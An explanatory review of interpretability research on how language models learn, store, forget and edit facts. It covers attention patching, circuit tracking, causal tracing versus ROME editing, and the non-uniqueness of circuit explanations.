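When no available output can distinguish between the candidate explanations, researchers have to examine the model's internals. They did this to find hidden knowledge and to determine when representations were lost after suppression in the artificial grammar.

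### Progress behind a flat curve

*How do language models learn facts?* gives a clear example of a model that changes inside while its performance stays the same. The researchers trained a 44-million-weight model from scratch on biographies of invented people. Every sentence gave the person's name before the fact, and the test sentences used templates that the model had not seen for that person.

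Researchers compared the model's loss on the facts with that of an ideal model that predicts answers only from how common each one is. With 500 equally common employers, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/500, so its loss is ln 500 ≈ 6.2. The real model soon reached this loss and stayed there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. It began to learn who worked where only after this plateau.

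The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that individual. The researchers also suspected a more specific bottleneck in attention, which has to carry information from the person's name to the place in the text where the model predicts the employer. Until it does, the training signal from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name, and the feed-forward blocks hardly learn to connect the name with the employer.

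They tested this with an experiment they call attention patching. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on each earlier token. The researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns that one of the saved copies produced for the same text. Training could change everything in the new model except these patterns.

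The new model learned faster when the saved copy came from later in the plateau. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. The reference model had therefore been making progress while its accuracy was near zero. It had needed many biographies to develop those patterns, so the amount of data may still have mattered.

Attention patterns from very early in training were an exception to the trend, as copies of the reference model saved after 500 and 1,000 updates provided worse patterns than an untrained model. By then the reference model's loss had improved, and it had learned which answers are common for each type of fact. But it attended more to the words that indicate the type than to the name, which made its attention less suitable for learning about individuals.

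The researchers also measured attention to names and found that it rose throughout the plateau. They describe this analysis as purely correlational. Attention patching is better evidence because researchers change the attention patterns and observe the effect on learning.

A behavioural test could have detected some of this hidden progress. One could train each of several checkpoints from the plateau on the same small group of new people and measure how quickly it learned about them. Faster learning from later checkpoints would show that something useful had developed, but not that it was in the attention patterns. The learning curve doesn't show that either, because the researchers found the same three phases when they replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which carries information through the text in a running summary.

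They also looked inside the model to find out why fine-tuning on new people makes it forget old ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, which largely rules out disrupted attention as the cause in this model. A small network with no attention reproduced the main features of the forgetting, and the researchers conclude that new facts corrupt the memories in the feed-forward blocks. The small network shows that such corruption is enough to cause forgetting, but it is weaker evidence that this happened in the full model. Dang and colleagues, however, found that attention to names fell when they fine-tuned a pretrained model on new facts, so the cause may differ between models.

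### Changing parts, stable performance

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models changed internally after they had learned their tasks, even though their performance on those tasks remained stable. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers tracked individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention pattern. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role towards the end of training, just as a different head took it on.

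To find out whether the model had also changed its method, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model completes the sentence about John and Mary. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, they then measured the expected heads' share of the total effect of all the heads that could have influenced it. This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, and it did not change dramatically during training. The model seems to have kept the same method even as different heads took over the steps.

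Whether this counts as an internal change depends on what the analysis is for. An explanation of the method at one checkpoint would still hold at a later one, but a tool that monitors a particular head might stop working without the model's answers visibly changing. The evidence for a stable method comes from a single simple task in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could behave differently. Recalling a stored fact may be one of these harder tasks.

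### Circuits for new facts

Ou and colleagues tracked circuits while models learned new facts. They invented a birth date, city, major, university and employer for each of 50,000 people. About a fifth of the names belonged to real celebrities, and the rest were made up. Each person had between 1 and 27 short biographies, with many people appearing rarely and a few often. The biographies totalled about 10 million tokens.

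They continued the pretraining of four models on this text and searched for circuits at successive checkpoints. Their search method, EAP-IG, gives a score to every connection through which one component's output reaches another. It compares a prompt about one person with a corrupted prompt about someone else:

score = (output for corrupted prompt − output for original prompt) × average gradient of the loss at the receiving component

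Each connection's score estimates how much the loss would change if that connection carried the information from the corrupted prompt. Ou and colleagues kept a fixed number of top-scoring connections in each model. They chose the number so that the circuit alone achieved over 70 per cent of the whole model's performance.

| Model | Weights | Connections | Kept in the circuit | Change of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
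| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 32,491 | 8,000 (25%) | After pass 7 of 25 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 231,877 | 20,000 (9%) | After pass 4 of 15 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 742,996 | 50,000 (7%) | After pass 1 of 10 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 886,597 | 50,000 (6%) | After pass 1 of 7 |

Ou and colleagues identify the changes of phase using circuit entropy, which applies Kim and colleagues' knowledge entropy to the connections' scores. It falls as a few connections come to dominate. In all four models it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the first period formation, in which the circuit takes shape, and the second optimisation, in which the layout is mostly settled and the computations within it improve.

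A curve that falls quickly and then levels off doesn't by itself show two phases, since any smooth exponential decline looks much the same. The larger models also reached the turning point after a single pass, which leaves very little data from before it. In a better test, the researchers took the circuit's layout in GPT-2 Small from four moments (the start of training, just before the turn, just after it, and the end) and ran each layout with the weights from every checkpoint. All four layouts improved during optimisation but not during formation, and the two later ones ended up performing 54 per cent better on average than the two earlier ones. The layout from just after the turn did about as well as the final one, so later progress must have come mainly from changes in the weights.

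Some of the 54 per cent may reflect how the circuits were chosen. The earliest layout comes from a model that did not yet know the facts, so the scores were based on little evidence. Repeating the search at the same checkpoint with different examples would show how much two layouts differ by chance.

Ou and colleagues distinguish mover heads, which attend mainly to the person's name and extract facts about that person, from relation heads, which attend to words such as "works for" and promote answers of the right type. During formation, mover heads appeared and relation heads became rarer, mostly in the middle and later layers. These proportions then stabilised while performance kept rising. The researchers conclude that the later layers first learn to extract a fact and the earlier layers then add to the information they hold about the person, an order they call deep-to-shallow.

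There is good evidence for the first half of this account, but the second half is more of an inference. It rests on two grounds: the layout had stopped changing while performance improved, and an earlier theory holds that the lower layers store such information. The researchers also found that the right answer became readable from the middle and later layers during optimisation, before the last layer had finished processing. This is consistent with the lower layers supplying richer information, though better extraction could have the same effect. The general order is also similar to that in the plateau experiment, where attention had to develop before the model could learn individual facts.

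### What did looking inside add?

Ou and colleagues did not need to analyse circuits to reach the first of their three main findings, that models learn new facts about celebrities more easily than facts about unknown people. The whole model's accuracy showed the same advantage, both when predicting the first token of each fact during training and when completing prompts such as "lives in the city of". They also did not need circuits to establish that frequent facts are easier to learn.

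Comparing circuits helped explain why rare facts are difficult. A circuit found with rare facts worked about as well on frequent facts as a circuit found with frequent ones, but circuits found with frequent facts did relatively poorly on rare facts. The connections found with rare facts are therefore good enough to retrieve a fact, and the problem seems to be that the model represents rarely mentioned people weakly. Scores for the whole model could not have shown whether the problem was in the connections or in the representations.

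The results on forgetting are harder to interpret. Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies and found that more than 60 per cent of the circuit's connections changed. Replaying some of the original text reduced the forgetting and reactivated parts of the old circuit. They take this as a sign that models can reactivate facts they seem to have forgotten. But replay also retrains the model on the old text, so the recovery could be ordinary relearning. Zheng and colleagues' purely behavioural test is more convincing on this point, because they tested recovery on facts they had left out of the retraining.

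### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They add random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it can no longer answer. Then they restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be

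(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in the feed-forward block of a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer. ROME's developers had used average tracing results to choose which layers to edit. If that reasoning held for individual facts, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At the layer where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

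These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures in that one layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But the conclusion also held in tests without this problem, where Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation in these tests, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

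Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change can override the answer. An override can work even if the original fact is stored somewhere else. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that edits by ROME and a related method, MEMIT, leave the original facts in place but take over the model's attention, which keeps those facts out of its answers. Masking a small set of weights could restore original answers, even for edited facts that weren't used to find the mask.

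Finer methods of localisation may be more useful. *SCAN* (2026) uses circuits to choose small groups of components to edit, and after 1,000 consecutive edits it outperformed other methods on almost every measure. A test of whether the localisation explains this result would compare it with the same kind of edit applied to the same number of components chosen another way.

Researchers can teach a model a fact without knowing where the model stores it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on synthetic documents implanted facts much more successfully than editing methods did. Giving those methods more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve their results.

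### How many circuits fit one behaviour?

Evidence from inside a model can also fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving some 45,500 explanations in total.

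The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. For a place to match, intervening on it had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

A researcher with full access to this network knows every weight and activation, and so knows exactly what it computes at that level, but more than one simplified description fits that computation. Stricter standards might rule out some of these descriptions, but Méloux and colleagues found that keeping only the simplest still left more than one. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

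The networks in the study were very small. Training one network on several functions reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had more, and the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. The study left open whether the problem carries over to language models, and several groups took up that question in 2026.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the same task of copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but they seem to share one mechanism. Circuits found with one group of tokens worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token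 also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers applied them to small models trained to switch between two rules, and found two mechanisms.

This makes it risky to infer a new mechanism from new connections. Many of the 60 per cent of connections that changed in Ou and colleagues' forgetting experiment could be interchangeable with the old ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also cites evidence that circuits found with EAP-IG, the method Ou and colleagues used, change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Ou and colleagues' comparison of circuits for rare and frequent facts is less vulnerable, because it tests what each circuit can do and not just which connections it contains.

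However, different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers search for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits did not function alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the consistency of circuits also depends on their level of detail. Circuits made of whole components are similar across both examples and tasks, since they consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

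Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons. The questions needed two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about only the first step often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the whole group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test.

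Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that setting neurons to zero, a common way to test whether they help a model recall facts, can give misleading results. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer in questions about capitals by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the first 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. These neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, whichever country the question was about.

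Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "Validation is not identification." A circuit can pass a performance test that other circuits would also pass. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section stating the assumptions needed to get from such a test to a causal claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that it may be easier to tell whether different methods arrive at equivalent descriptions than whether any of them has found the true one. For new facts, that would mean checking whether probes, patching and circuits give matching results for when and where a model changes.

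### What each method can settle

Barez and colleagues recommend internal analysis when researchers need to know how a model produces a behaviour or whether it lacks an ability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present. Internal analysis cannot easily show that an ability is absent either, because it may find one pathway and miss others.

| Method | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
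|---|---|---|
| Answers and log-probabilities | What the model does with given prompts, and how this changes | How it does it, and whether it holds facts that it never gives |
| Behavioural experiments that change the training | Which of the proposed mechanisms make wrong predictions | Which is right among those that predict the same result |
| Linear probes | Whether activations contain some piece of information | Whether the model uses it |
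| Patching or removing components | Whether those components affect the result | Whether others could do the same, and whether they carry the fact itself |
| Circuits | Which connections are enough for most of the performance on a task | Whether other circuits would do as well |
| Editing weights | Whether a change in one place alters the answer | Where the model stored the original fact |
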